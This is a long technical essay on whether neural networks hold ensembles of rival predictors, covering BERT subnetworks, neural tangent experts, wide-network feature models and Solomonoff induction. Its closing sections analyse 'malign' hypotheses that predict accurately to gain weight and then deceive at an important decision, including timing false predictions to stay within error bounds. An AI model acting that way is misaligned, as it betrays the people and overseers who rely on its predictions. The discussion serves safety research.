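Searching for a subnetwork with a particular behaviour can create that behaviour, for instance by removing the parts that normally suppress it. However, when the training data included examples that fitted only the main-verb rule, the subnetwork for the first-verb rule disappeared. The search therefore can't produce just any rule, so the finding is good evidence that one network can contain what is needed for two complete solutions, although it doesn't show that the solutions use separate parts.

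### The heuristic core

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, tested how much such subnetworks share, using a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut for this task is to say yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. This often works on ordinary examples but fails on specially written ones. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains all the words of "The actor ran" but doesn't imply it.

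They searched for the half of the model's components that best matched the full model's predictions, and removed the rest. They ran the search 12 times with different random seeds. On ordinary examples, all 12 subnetworks came within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy. On the "if" sentences, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. The subnetwork that did best on these sentences did poorly on sentences with the subject and object swapped, and another showed the opposite pattern.

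BERT therefore looks like a committee whose members agree on easy cases and disagree on hard ones, but its subnetworks share parts. Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in all 12 subnetworks. The same nine appeared in all 12 smaller subnetworks, which had 70% of the components removed and did reasonably well on ordinary examples but almost always answered wrongly when the shortcut was misleading. The subnetworks also shared every feed-forward layer, because the search never removed one.

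Overlap alone doesn't rule out competition, because even rival solutions might need the same parts to read the input. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore removed some of the nine shared heads from the full model. If these heads belonged to a shortcut that competed with a better solution, removing them should help on the hard examples. In most cases it did the opposite:

| Heads removed | Ordinary examples | Subject and object swapped | "If" sentences |
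|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| The same head and two others | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| Head 10 in layer 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |

Removing one head cut the model's accuracy on the swapped sentences by almost half, and removing three cut it to almost zero, yet accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. So the parts that support the shortcut also support the better solution. The head in the last row is an exception. The model did better on the "if" sentences without it, so some of the shared heads may compete with the better solution.

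The attention patterns suggest why the better solution needs these heads. Four of the nine heads connect words that occur in both sentences. Matching these words is enough for the shortcut, but it is also a useful first step towards detecting that "the doctor advised the president" and "the president advised the doctor" have the same words in different roles.

The order of events during training fits this explanation, since the nine heads were in place before BERT began to do well on the hard examples. Bhaskar and colleagues also measured the model's *effective size*, the size of the smallest subnetwork that can match its accuracy. On hard examples, it rose sharply as the model began to generalise, whereas in Merrill and colleagues' networks it fell. This difference makes sense if Merrill's networks replaced the old solution with a compact rival, while BERT kept its old solution and added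 parts to it. The BERT subnetworks are therefore more like copies of one program, each with different checks deleted, than like rival programs.

### From BERT to larger models

Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but they warn that models with more than 7 billion parameters may learn to generalise differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) provides some evidence from Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. The circuits for six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of which were feed-forward layers. This shows extensive sharing between tasks, but not between rival solutions to the same task.

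The results also depend on how finely researchers divide the network. Circuits of individual neurons were considerably more specific to one task than circuits of whole layers and heads. Two rival solutions could therefore share a feed-forward layer but use different neurons in it. Bhaskar and colleagues kept or removed whole layers and heads, so they couldn't have detected this.

### Wrong answers built on right ones

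Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, did look at individual neurons. They trained a four-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers and gave it random wrong answers for 5% of the training sums. The model could learn these answers only by heart, which is a clear reason to expect a separate memory to develop alongside its method for adding.

Early in training, the model answered even the mislabelled sums correctly. It later learned the wrong answers but kept computing the right ones. Du and colleagues converted the activity after each layer into a prediction of the answer's first digit. After the second-to-last layer, the prediction was the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised wrong digit for about a tenth. After the last layer, it was the wrong digit almost every time.

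Training had stored the wrong answers by slightly changing neurons the model already used for addition. One neuron, for example, fired strongly when a sum was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the training data gave 6108. The neuron's activation on this sum fell from 2.07, when the model still answered correctly, to 0.18 after it had learned the wrong answer. The neuron's response to most other sums stayed roughly the same. When the researchers restored the earlier activations in the higher layers, the model lost much of its ability to give the memorised answers but added about as well as before.

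They found similar dependence in a model that answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Giving a memorised wrong answer doesn't require identifying the mentor, yet removing the mentor's identity from the model's internal activity made the model less likely to give that answer. Both models were small and each learned only one artificial task, but if separate memories were the natural solution, these tasks should have produced them.

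### Training one network to act as three

A single network can still hold complete and nearly independent predictors when trained to do so. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers this way in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*. Their method, *MIMO* (multi-input, multi-output), feeds the network several images at once and gives it one output for each. During training, the images are different, and the network has to classify each one at the matching output. To classify a new image, the user enters it in every input slot and averages the probabilities from the outputs. Only the first and last layers need to change, which adds about 0.03% to the number of parameters.

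The predictors separate when they are given different images because information about one image doesn't help to classify another. With three inputs, almost every internal value responded to changes in only one of them, so the network had split into three parts, though nobody had specified where to divide it. The predictors' outputs also disagreed with each other about as often as those of separately trained networks do.

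On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this produced most of the benefit of an ordinary ensemble:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard network | 79.8% |
| One input, three outputs | 79.5% |
| MIMO, three inputs and three outputs | 82.0% |
| Four separate networks | 82.7% |

Training scored each output of the one-input, three-output network separately, but the outputs all relied on the same features and made nearly identical predictions. So scoring each predictor separately isn't enough to make them independent. Training also has to discourage them from sharing features, and ordinary training on one input at a time doesn't do that.

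Performance peaked with two to four predictors, because each additional one left less of the network's limited capacity for the others. A standard 50-layer network couldn't support two independent predictors on ImageNet, a larger dataset. Giving both inputs the same image 60% of the time improved the results, which allowed the predictors to share features but made them less independent.

### Four tests for rival solutions

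All of these candidates pass the test of scope, since each can give a complete prediction for any input in its task. They differ on the other three:

| Candidate members | Can they run alone? | Does past success set their weights? | Are they independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chains stored in a memorising transformer | No | Yes, within each sequence | No |
| Memorising and generalising circuits | Mostly | Partly, during training | No |
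| Large and small groups of neurons in grokking | Yes | No | Largely |
| BERT subnetworks | Yes | No | No |
| MIMO predictors | Probably | No, the weights are equal | Nearly |

Networks restricted to either the memorising or the generalising circuit kept much of their performance after minor changes, so each circuit can mostly run alone. MIMO's predictors can probably run alone too, because they share so few internal values, but Havasi and colleagues didn't isolate them to check.

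In these examples, no network both gives its members their own parts and weighs them by their success. A transformer can reweight many Markov chains after every new state because they are all points in one shared code, and the same layers turn that code into predictions. MIMO's predictors have their own parts, but nothing in the network compares their past accuracy, so a predictor that has made many mistakes counts as much as one that has made none.

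## Is gradient descent a Bayesian update over parts of a network?

In theory, each member of an ensemble can have its own part of a network and be weighted by its past success. Benjamin and colleagues showed that a classifier with N parameters is approximately a weighted average of N classifiers, one per parameter, which they called the *neural tangent ensemble*. They also showed that a modified form of gradient descent updates the weights in this average by Bayes' rule. These results depend on the network changing very little during training. Extremely wide networks can meet this condition, but a simple model of such networks suggests that they add up huge numbers of weak features, whereas a Bayesian mixture would pick out the few good ones.

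### One classifier per parameter

Benjamin and colleagues wanted networks to learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. A Bayesian mixture of fixed hypotheses can do this because its final weights don't depend on the order of the data, so they looked for such a mixture inside an ordinary network.

Take a starting network that gives answer y the probability p₀(y), and change each parameter i by a small amount Δwᵢ. The new probability is approximately

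p(y) ≈ p₀(y) + Δw₁g₁(y) + Δw₂g₂(y) + …

where the slope gᵢ(y) is how fast p₀(y) rises as parameter i increases. This is not yet an ensemble, because the changes can be negative and the slopes are not probabilities.

Let z be the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. The fractions |Δwᵢ|/z are positive and sum to one, so they can serve as weights. An average of N copies of p₀ is still p₀, so each term in the sum can take one copy. This gives

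p(y) ≈ (|Δw₁|/z) p₁(y) + (|Δw₂|/z) p₂(y) + …

with one *neural tangent expert* for each parameter:

pᵢ(y) = p₀(y) × (1 + z × sᵢ × slope of log p₀(y))

Here sᵢ is +1 if parameter i went up and −1 if it went down, and the slope is again with respect to parameter i. Since p₀ always sums to one, its slopes sum to zero across the answers, so the expert's probabilities also sum to one. None of these probabilities is negative as long as z is small enough. In effect, expert i is the starting network with the total change, z, applied to parameter i alone.

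Suppose a starting network gives a picture a probability of 0.60 of showing a cat, and has only three parameters, which have moved by a total of 0.1:

| Parameter | Change | Slope of P(cat) | Expert's weight | Expert's P(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.03 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | +0.02 | −3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The weighted average of the experts is 0.67. Adding the three effects directly gives the same result: 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.03 − 0.06 = 0.67.

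### From Bayes' rule to gradient descent

If the picture does show a cat, Bayes' rule multiplies the three weights by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 and divides the results by 0.67. The new weights are about 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09. Since the weights measure how far the parameters have moved, this update moves the parameters too. They now differ from their starting values by about +0.060, −0.031 and +0.009.

Without the rescaling that keeps the total at z, the same update can be written as an addition:

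new Δwᵢ = Δwᵢ + z|Δwᵢ| × slope of log p₀(correct answer)

This is a step of gradient descent on the log loss of one example, with a separate learning rate of z|Δwᵢ| for each parameter. For the first parameter, the slope of the logarithm is 2/0.6, or about 3.3, so the step is 0.1 × 0.05 × 3.3 ≈ 0.017. The change grows from 0.050 to 0.067, and rescaling reduces it to 0.060.

Unlike the Bayesian version, ordinary training usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples, measures the slope at the current parameters and lets the total change grow. In the Bayesian version, a parameter that hasn't moved has a learning rate of zero, so it never moves, just as Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis with a prior of zero. Bayesian training therefore has to begin with a small random change to every parameter. A parameter also can't move back past its starting value, because Bayes'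 rule never makes a positive weight negative.

The two methods can also end at different points. Suppose a network starts by giving every picture's correct answer a probability of 0.5. Expert 1 raises this to 0.80 on photographs and leaves drawings at 0.50. Expert 2 leaves photographs at 0.50 and raises drawings to 0.79. For one photograph and one drawing, expert 1 gives the two correct answers a joint probability of 0.400, expert 2 gives 0.395, and an equal mixture gives 0.65 × 0.645 ≈ 0.419. The equal mixture is best, but after a thousand such pairs Bayes' rule favours expert 1 by almost 300,000 to one. The network would then have made nearly all of its change in one parameter, when changing both would have been better.

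Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that posterior probabilities are the best weights only if the experts are independent and at least one of them is correct. Neural tangent experts meet neither condition, so the researchers suggest that a different rule could improve on gradient descent.

### What happens in finite networks

The experts stay fixed only in the *lazy regime*, in which the parameters move so little during training that the network stays close to its linear approximation. Some networks approach this regime as their layers become infinitely wide. If a network ends in a softmax, reaching this regime depends on the scale of its outputs as well as its width, because the softmax is nonlinear.

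In real networks, the slopes change. Benjamin and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on handwritten digits and found that the experts changed, though less in wider networks. In a network with 1,000 units per layer, the gradients quickly diverged from those at the start, and as they did, training by the exact Bayesian rule broke down.

Benjamin and colleagues cover such networks by letting the starting point follow the network at a small fixed distance, so each step changes the experts themselves. If the distance is the same for every parameter, the rule becomes ordinary gradient descent, except that it subtracts the average gradient from each parameter's gradient. But the experts' weights are then equal again after every step. Since past data affect the experts' predictions but not their weights, this is no longer a Bayesian mixture of fixed hypotheses.

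They also tested whether training that is closer to the Bayesian rule makes networks forget less. The networks learned five versions of the digit task in sequence, each with its pixels shuffled differently. *Momentum*, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one, made networks forget more. This fits the theory, because momentum counts old examples repeatedly. However, when they cleared the accumulated momentum between tasks, a very high momentum setting worked well, so at least some of the harm seems to come from old steps carrying over into a new task.

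Wider networks forgot less with plain gradient descent, but not with Adam, a method that rescales each parameter's steps. This also fits the theory, though earlier studies explained the benefit of width by saying that the gradients of different tasks interfere less when there are more parameters. The experiments used batches of 128 examples, whereas the exact equivalence holds for one example at a time. The results support the practical advice better than the claim that training is Bayesian.

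### Complete predictors that barely differ

Each neural tangent expert is formally a complete hypothesis, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer for every input. But its predictions come almost entirely from the starting network, which all the experts share.

To guarantee that the experts give valid probabilities, Benjamin and colleagues assume that z times the slope of any log probability is less than one. An expert can then at most double the probability that the starting network gives to an answer. Most experts change it much less. If the slope is spread evenly over a million parameters, each expert can change a probability by at most about 0.1%.

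This also limits the ensemble, because an average can't lie outside the range of its members. An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%. Within the guaranteed range, a single set of fixed experts can therefore describe a rise in that probability to at most 20%, apart from the small terms that the approximation ignores. Describing a network that has become 99% sure requires a new starting point, and so a new set of experts.

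The decomposition is also not unique. It works for both trained and untrained networks, and from any starting point close enough to the network. It also depends on how one writes the parameters. For example, replacing two parameters with their sum and difference gives different experts without changing the network's function. The ensemble follows from the first-order approximation, so it isn't evidence that training has built separate predictors.

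### A few perfect features among many random ones

Very wide networks offer another ensemble that one can write down exactly. In a common form of the infinite-width limit, training changes only the last layer's weights, so the neurons below keep computing what they did at random initialization, and the last layer learns how to add up their outputs. According to *Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to Bayesian theories of wide networks, the main drawback of this limit is that the network's internal representations don't depend on the task.

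With enough random neurons, a few may already compute the right answer before training. A toy model shows how much the trained network would rely on them. Suppose there are d training examples, each labeled +1 or −1, and a very large number of features that also output +1 or −1. A fraction p of the features are perfect, meaning they match every label. The rest are random and output +1 or −1 with equal probability on each example.

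Many combinations of features fit the labels. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from weights of zero, finds the combination with the smallest sum of squared weights. In this solution, each feature's weight is proportional to its *agreement* with the labels (matches minus mismatches). The feature's contribution to the fit is its weight times its agreement, so the contribution is proportional to the agreement squared.

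A perfect feature has an agreement of d, so it contributes in proportion to d². A random feature's agreement is typically about √d in either direction, so it contributes in proportion to d on average. With 1,000 examples, for instance, a random feature might match 516 labels and miss 484, an agreement of 32. Its weight is about 3% of a perfect feature's weight, and its contribution about 0.1%. But there may be so many random features that they still dominate. The perfect features' share of the fit is

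pd² / (pd² + (1 − p)d) = pd / (pd + 1 − p)

If a perfect feature has complexity C, meaning p = 2⁻ᶜ, the perfect features account for more than half of the fit only when d exceeds about 2ᶜ.

| Complexity C | Share of fit with 1,000 examples | Examples needed for half of the fit | Examples needed for half of the weight in a Bayesian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 31 | 5 |
| 10 | 49% | 1,023 | 10 |
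| 15 | 3% | about 33,000 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.1% | about 1 million | 20 |

In the last column, the same features are hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture with equal priors. Each random feature matches the next label with probability one half, and a hypothesis that predicts a label with certainty loses all its weight if it is wrong. After d examples, only a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the random features remain. The perfect features therefore hold half of the total weight after about C examples, and 99.9% after ten more.

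Training a wide network in this way has an *ensemble prior*, a tendency to fit the data with many weak features rather than a few good ones. With each extra unit of complexity, the perfect features need twice as much data to dominate the fit, whereas in a Bayesian mixture they need only one more example.

The shares in the table measure how strongly the perfect features affect the output, not how often the network is right. At C = 20, the perfect features would give a new input a score of only 0.001 in the right direction, whereas the training examples score 1. In the toy model, the random features would cancel out on new inputs, so this score would still have the correct sign. But real neurons are not independent, and correlated errors across many of them could easily outweigh this score.

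The result also depends on how the network is trained. A penalty on the squares of the last layer's weights doesn't help, because it favours the same kind of solution. A penalty on their absolute values would make a large difference, because the combinations with the smallest penalty would use only features that match every label or miss every label. Other starting weights or learning rates can let the earlier layers learn, so the features no longer stay fixed.

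### Solomonoff induction

*Solomonoff induction* takes the Bayesian approach to its limit by averaging over every possible program. A program that is K bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, which is the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard formula:

M(x) = the sum of 2⁻ᴷ over all programs whose output begins with x

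The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Suppose only three programs fit the sequence so far. One is 10 bits long and the other two are 12 bits long, so their weights are in the ratio 4:1:1. If the shortest program and one of the others output a 1 next, the probability of a 1 is 5/6.

By the usual guarantee for mixtures, if a program K bits long predicts the data well, Solomonoff induction's total loss is at most K bits higher than that program's, however long the sequence. Programs are not random neurons, so K and the toy model's C measure complexity differently, but the contrast between linear and exponential data requirements remains.

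No computer can run Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg gives a short argument that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor and always output a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor never learns the resulting sequence.

The weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language can be long in another. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) propose giving the programs access to all the information the learner already has. A short program could then download a useful tool instead of containing it. They prove that, up to a fixed constant, another predictor can beat this version only to the extent that its own code contains extra information about the data.

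They also see preliminary evidence that the best AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg doubts that such comparisons explain much. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation under a suitable choice of programming language and limits on computing time. A useful comparison must specify which patterns a network favours and how much data it needs to learn them. The toy model does this for one kind of infinitely wide network, and the result is very different from Solomonoff induction.

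### When the features learn

Practical networks usually change their features during training. *Lecture notes* links this ability to better performance and to learning from fewer examples than networks in the infinite-width limit. In the toy model, if training raised the share of perfect features from one in a million to only one in 32, their contribution to the fit with 1,000 examples would rise from 0.1% to 97%.

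Recent theory suggests that the change can be abrupt. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks trained by a noisy form of gradient descent. At infinite width, its theory reduces to regression on fixed features. At finite width, it predicts a sudden transition at which the network aligns with the function it is learning. The basic theory predicted roughly when this would happen but greatly underestimated how much predictions on new data would improve. It matched the experiments after the addition of a feedback effect, in which the network's selection of useful inputs reinforces itself.

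Learning features also makes the parts of a network less independent. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) compares infinitely wide networks with networks whose width grows in proportion to the amount of data. In the proportional networks, training measurably shifts the hidden-layer weights and makes them correlated with one another, while in the infinite-width limit it leaves their statistics unchanged. The infinite-width limit therefore keeps the members of the ensemble fixed, but it also prevents the network from learning better ones.

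Learned features might bring networks closer to Solomonoff induction. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the size of a network's weights already strongly favours functions that short programs can compute. Ebtekar and colleagues mention a related result connecting one measure of weight size in residual networks to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function, but they caution that nobody knows whether practical training minimises that measure. Even if it does, training would produce a single simple function, whereas Solomonoff induction averages over many programs.

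### Which network training finds

Several other results connect gradient descent with Bayesian inference, but their hypotheses are whole networks. Mingard and colleagues compared training with random sampling of the parameters. They ruled out any function that didn't fit all the training labels, so the data didn't change the relative odds of the functions that remained. Those odds came from the prior probabilities, which can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions. The optimiser and batch size still measurably affected which functions training found.

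Pakman and colleagues found that small networks trained by gradient descent did much better on new data than typical randomly chosen networks that fit the same training data. With the simplest design and 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical random network got 28.5% of new images right, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. If training were nothing more than sampling from the networks that fit the data, the two should do equally well.

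The gap may also depend on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for neural networks. It proves that guessing parameters until they fit the data generalises better as depth increases but worse as width increases, where it also generalises worse than gradient descent.

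Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves a guarantee for averaging over every setting of a network's parameters, starting from a uniform prior over a bounded range. Pick any setting w that predicts well, and find what fraction of all settings make nearly the same predictions as w on every possible input. The average's expected total loss exceeds that of w by at most

−log₂(fraction) + Nε

Here N is the number of examples, and ε is the largest allowed difference between the log probabilities, in bits. If one setting in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ comes within 0.001 bits of w, the extra loss over a million examples is at most 5,000 + 1,000 = 6,000 bits, or 0.006 bits per example. This is the usual guarantee for Bayesian mixtures, with a group of similar networks in place of a single member. It holds even if later examples differ in kind from earlier ones.

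Bushnaq also asks whether averaging over networks is nearly as good as averaging over programs with limited time and memory. Averaging over programs seems likely to be nearly as good as averaging over networks, because a program with enough resources can simulate a network. But many families of functions with adjustable parameters can't simulate general programs, so Bushnaq expects the answer to be no for some network designs. It might be yes for transformers that write out their reasoning, but Bushnaq's attempts to prove this ran into trouble because unused parameters interfere with the computation.

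This guarantee applies to a predictor that runs every possible network and averages the results. Gradient descent produces only one network. The guarantee doesn't cover that network, which could consist entirely of fragments.

### Applying the four tests

Neural tangent experts formally pass the test of scope, and one can run a close approximation of an expert by changing one parameter of the starting network. But if the starting network is untrained, each expert is a random network with one parameter changed. Its predictions are complete but almost worthless, so passing the tests of scope and separability means little in this case.

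The experts also pass the weighting test if they stay fixed and training follows the modified rule, but ordinary training of a finite network satisfies neither condition. The experts fail the independence test because they share the starting network's errors. If the errors of every pair of experts have a correlation of 0.99, averaging a million experts still leaves 99% of a single expert's error variance.

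Each random feature in the toy model gives a separately readable output for every input, but most predict no better than a coin toss. Their weights depend on their past success, though much less sharply than in a Bayesian mixture. A feature that gets 516 of 1,000 labels right keeps a small positive weight, and one that gets 484 right has a negative weight, which a Bayesian mixture doesn't allow. The toy model assumes that the random features are independent, but the correlated weights in networks that learn features suggest that real neurons are not.

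## Could a hypothesis with its own aims survive in such an ensemble?

A Bayesian mixture gives more weight to hypotheses that predict accurately, however they produce their predictions. One of these hypotheses could be a program that simulates intelligent beings, and those beings could predict accurately to gain influence over the people who use the mixture. Their program would gain weight just as an honest one would. The beings could later make a false prediction when someone was about to act on it. AI safety researchers call such a hypothesis *malign*.

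### Christiano's argument

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that malign hypotheses might hold much of the weight in Solomonoff induction, the mixture of all programs that favours short ones. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Such a program states only the laws of physics and a starting condition, so it can be short even if intelligent life later evolves there.
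2. A civilisation in one of these universes works out that a short program generates its world. It also realises that people elsewhere may use Solomonoff induction to make decisions.
3. The civilisation guesses what data those people have. It also guesses how a program might read a string of data out of its universe, perhaps from one particular place, and writes its predictions there.
4. As long as the predictions match the data, the program keeps its weight relative to the best honest programs, while less accurate ones fall behind.
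5. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, the civilisation writes something false that serves its own ends.

The civilisation's plans don't add to the program's length, because they follow from running it. An honest program has to simulate our universe and then use extra bits to specify where in it the data come from, such as one camera on one planet.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why the malign program might save some of these bits. Wyeth had previously thought that if Solomonoff induction gave such simulations serious weight, people should too, so it wouldn't count as an attack. But Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. Before any data arrive, it allows that its readings could come from inside a star or a dust cloud, and the honest program uses up bits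 ruling these places out. The simulating civilisation cares only about places where someone makes decisions, so it rules out the others without making the malign program longer. If this made the malign program ten bits shorter than the honest one overall, it would start with 1,024 times the weight, and that ratio would not change if both programs predicted equally well.

Wyeth finds no obvious flaw in the logic but thinks it depends on many conditions. The simulating universe has to be simple, evolve life fairly early and contain a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants have to care about influencing other universes, and they may have to coordinate with other civilisations trying to do the same. The hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without the interference it predicted. Wyeth guesses that Solomonoff induction probably isn't malign in practice.

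Another objection is that the civilisation couldn't find out which part of its universe the program reads. Nothing inside the simulation depends on the program's output rule, so no experiment could reveal it. The reply is that the civilisation could write its predictions in many places with little effort. Most would be in places the program doesn't read, but most programs that read data from an arbitrary place in our universe would miss our camera too, and only the relative odds matter. The dispute is still open. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a forum's list of posts on the subject, includes contributions on both sides from 2018 to 2025.

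### Choosing the moment

A malign hypothesis has to predict on every input that affects its weight, and predict well enough to keep that weight. It also has to recognise important decisions, because a false prediction can greatly reduce its weight. If the malign hypothesis gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.01 and an equally weighted honest rival gives it 0.99, the malign hypothesis's weight falls from one half to one hundredth.

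The usual guarantee for mixtures does little to prevent a few well-timed false predictions. If the honest program is 100 bits long, the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits higher than that program's. But suppose malign hypotheses hold 90% of the weight and predict that a dangerous plan is safe, while the honest program holds the other 10% and correctly predicts disaster. The mixture then gives disaster a probability of 0.1, for a loss of about 3.3 bits. The guarantee allows thirty such mistakes, and a single one could be enough to cause a disaster.

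Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about this. One trusted the limit on total error, even for a practical version of Solomonoff induction that averages over programs up to a fixed length and running time. Another replied that a hypothesis with its own goals could time its false predictions to stay within the limit. It could also make false predictions about actions that nobody is likely to take, since no outcome would expose them.

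*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) answers Christiano directly, arguing that a hypothesis with a hidden agenda would be penalized twice. If the hypothesis needed ten extra bits to describe an agent, its prior would be divided by 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would probably take many more bits. Changes that serve the agenda would also tend to make the hypothesis's predictions worse.

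Neither penalty clearly applies to the hypotheses that Christiano described. Their agenda arises from simple physics, so it may need no extra instructions. A hypothesis that deviates once, after years of accurate predictions, incurs the second penalty only after the damage is done. The reply works better for the paper's hypotheses, which describe the world as a set of variables with sparse cause-and-effect links. An agent would have to be added explicitly to such a model. The paper itself calls for more research on the threat.

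Bayes' rule can also favour a harmful hypothesis that contains no civilisation, if the hypothesis can influence the events it predicts. Suppose each hypothesis in a mixture writes a diagnostic log, and people act on the logs. One log contains a stock tip that makes investors buy an obscure share, and its price jumps. If that hypothesis gave the jump a probability of 0.9 and the others gave it 0.01, its weight relative to theirs rises ninetyfold. A log that made markets calmer would help every hypothesis to predict, so it would bring no relative advantage. Bayes' rule can therefore raise the weight of a hypothesis that makes events harder for the others to predict. This can't happen when developers fix the data before training, because no output can then change the data.

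### Does gradient descent keep rival hypotheses alive?

A Bayesian learner changes only the weights of its hypotheses, not the hypotheses themselves. Gradient descent changes a single set of parameters step by step, which is more like revising one hypothesis than choosing among many. If part of a network pushes towards a wrong answer on a training example, the gradient can change what that part computes as well as reduce its influence. But the gradient can't correct a deviation that never occurs in training.

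Some researchers picture a large network as a bag of hypotheses. They draw on the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which says that a large untrained network already contains small subnetworks, or "tickets", that could learn the task by themselves. In a simplified version of this picture, each neuron in the second-to-last layer carries the output of one ticket, and training mostly adjusts how much the final layer relies on each. A malign ticket could then survive training despite some bad outputs, as long as it did better than the others overall.

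Critics ask where these tickets are, and how parts of a network could work against each other on a fixed training set. On the first question, the heuristic core in BERT suggests that apparently separate solutions can share many of their parts. The second is hard to answer because a ticket that can't affect the data can gain influence only by predicting better. It would have more opportunity to work against the others if the network's outputs affected its later training data, or if the trained network kept learning from its inputs. The transformers that assign weights to Markov chains do keep learning from their inputs, and they come close to containing a real Bayesian mixture. But the mixture's members are tables of probabilities, which are far too simple to have aims.

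A strong reading of the lottery ticket hypothesis implies that malign tickets exist before training starts. Someone could expand any ordinary training set with a few examples that teach harmful behaviour. If training only picks out existing tickets, any network that could learn from the expanded set must already contain a ticket that behaves harmfully on the added examples and does just as well as the harmless tickets on the ordinary ones.

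One good reply is that harmless tickets may vastly outnumber the malign one, and if they all predict equally well, nothing in training would increase the malign ticket's share. Another is that the second training set may create the harmful behaviour rather than find it. Being able to train a network to misbehave doesn't show that it already contains a part that would.

*Logical induction* sets probabilities through a simulated market, and fragments resemble the traders in that market more than they resemble hypotheses. A hypothesis in a mixture has to predict everything, while a trader can bet on just the few questions it has information about. A heuristic neuron is similarly selective. Unlike a neuron, however, a trader has a budget that grows when its bets succeed and shrinks when they fail, so a malign trader could build up its funds and then spend them on moving one important price. Lottery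 tickets, unlike heuristic neurons, are meant to be hypotheses about all the data, even though each occupies only a small part of the network.

Even if training searches through whole hypotheses, it may keep only one. Looking for a network that fits the data resembles looking for the single most probable hypothesis, and running one hypothesis takes much less compute than running them all. A trained network could then be malign as a whole, but it wouldn't contain a malign minority.

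Others expect efficient algorithms to weigh several plausible hypotheses without running every possible one. A malign hypothesis would itself do something similar, because it has to track both its own plans and the honest prediction it imitates. But it needs to consider only a short list, and nobody knows how to write an efficient algorithm whose list reliably includes the true hypothesis.

One proposed safeguard runs the most probable hypotheses side by side and asks a person whenever they disagree. It works only if at least one of them is honest. Some researchers think malign hypotheses could start with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the true one. If so, the system would have to consider hypotheses with a tiny fraction of the top hypothesis's weight, and there could be far too many to run.

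### How much one member can change

A malign member's influence depends on how the ensemble combines its members. Suppose a system has to choose between answer A, which is right, and answer B, which a malign member favours.

An equal mixture of two hypotheses, one certain of answer A and the other certain of answer B, gives B a probability of 0.5. If training instead selects one of them, B gets either 0 or 1. The average over many training runs might still be 0.5, but each network would be entirely honest or entirely malign. If the logits are summed, and one fragment adds 2 to the logit of B while the rest of the network adds 10 to the logit of A, softmax gives B a probability of about 0.03%, compared with 0.005% without the fragment.

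| Illustration | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| Equal mixture of two hypotheses | 50% |
| One selected hypothesis | 0% or 100% |
| Logits: 2 for B, 10 for A | 0.03% |
| Logits: 10 for B, 10 for A | 50% |
| Logits: 12 for B, 10 for A | 88% |
| Logits: 2 for B, 1 for A | 73% |

The last three rows show that adding logits isn't safe in itself. In a mixture, a member with 1% of the weight can't move a probability by more than one percentage point. The softmax sets no such limit, so a fragment with a large enough logit can dominate all the others. Weak fragments can also matter. One can decide a close case, and five that each add 2 to B would match the 10 for A. In the chess network Leela, for example, late layers that favored cautious moves sometimes overrode the right move.

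But to act like a malign hypothesis, a fragment would also need to influence the output at the right moment. A neuron that responds to even numbers can't detect an important decision. Other parts of the network could detect one and send the neuron a signal, but then the ability to control the timing belongs to a larger part of the network, perhaps all of it.

### When the whole network is the hypothesis

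A network of simple rules could still pursue an aim of its own that no single rule represents, just as a computer can play chess although none of its transistors can. It could also deviate only in certain cases without containing a rival hypothesis. Du and colleagues' addition network produced its memorised wrong answers with many of the same neurons as its correct ones. That network had no aims, but one that did could deviate through the same kind of mechanism.

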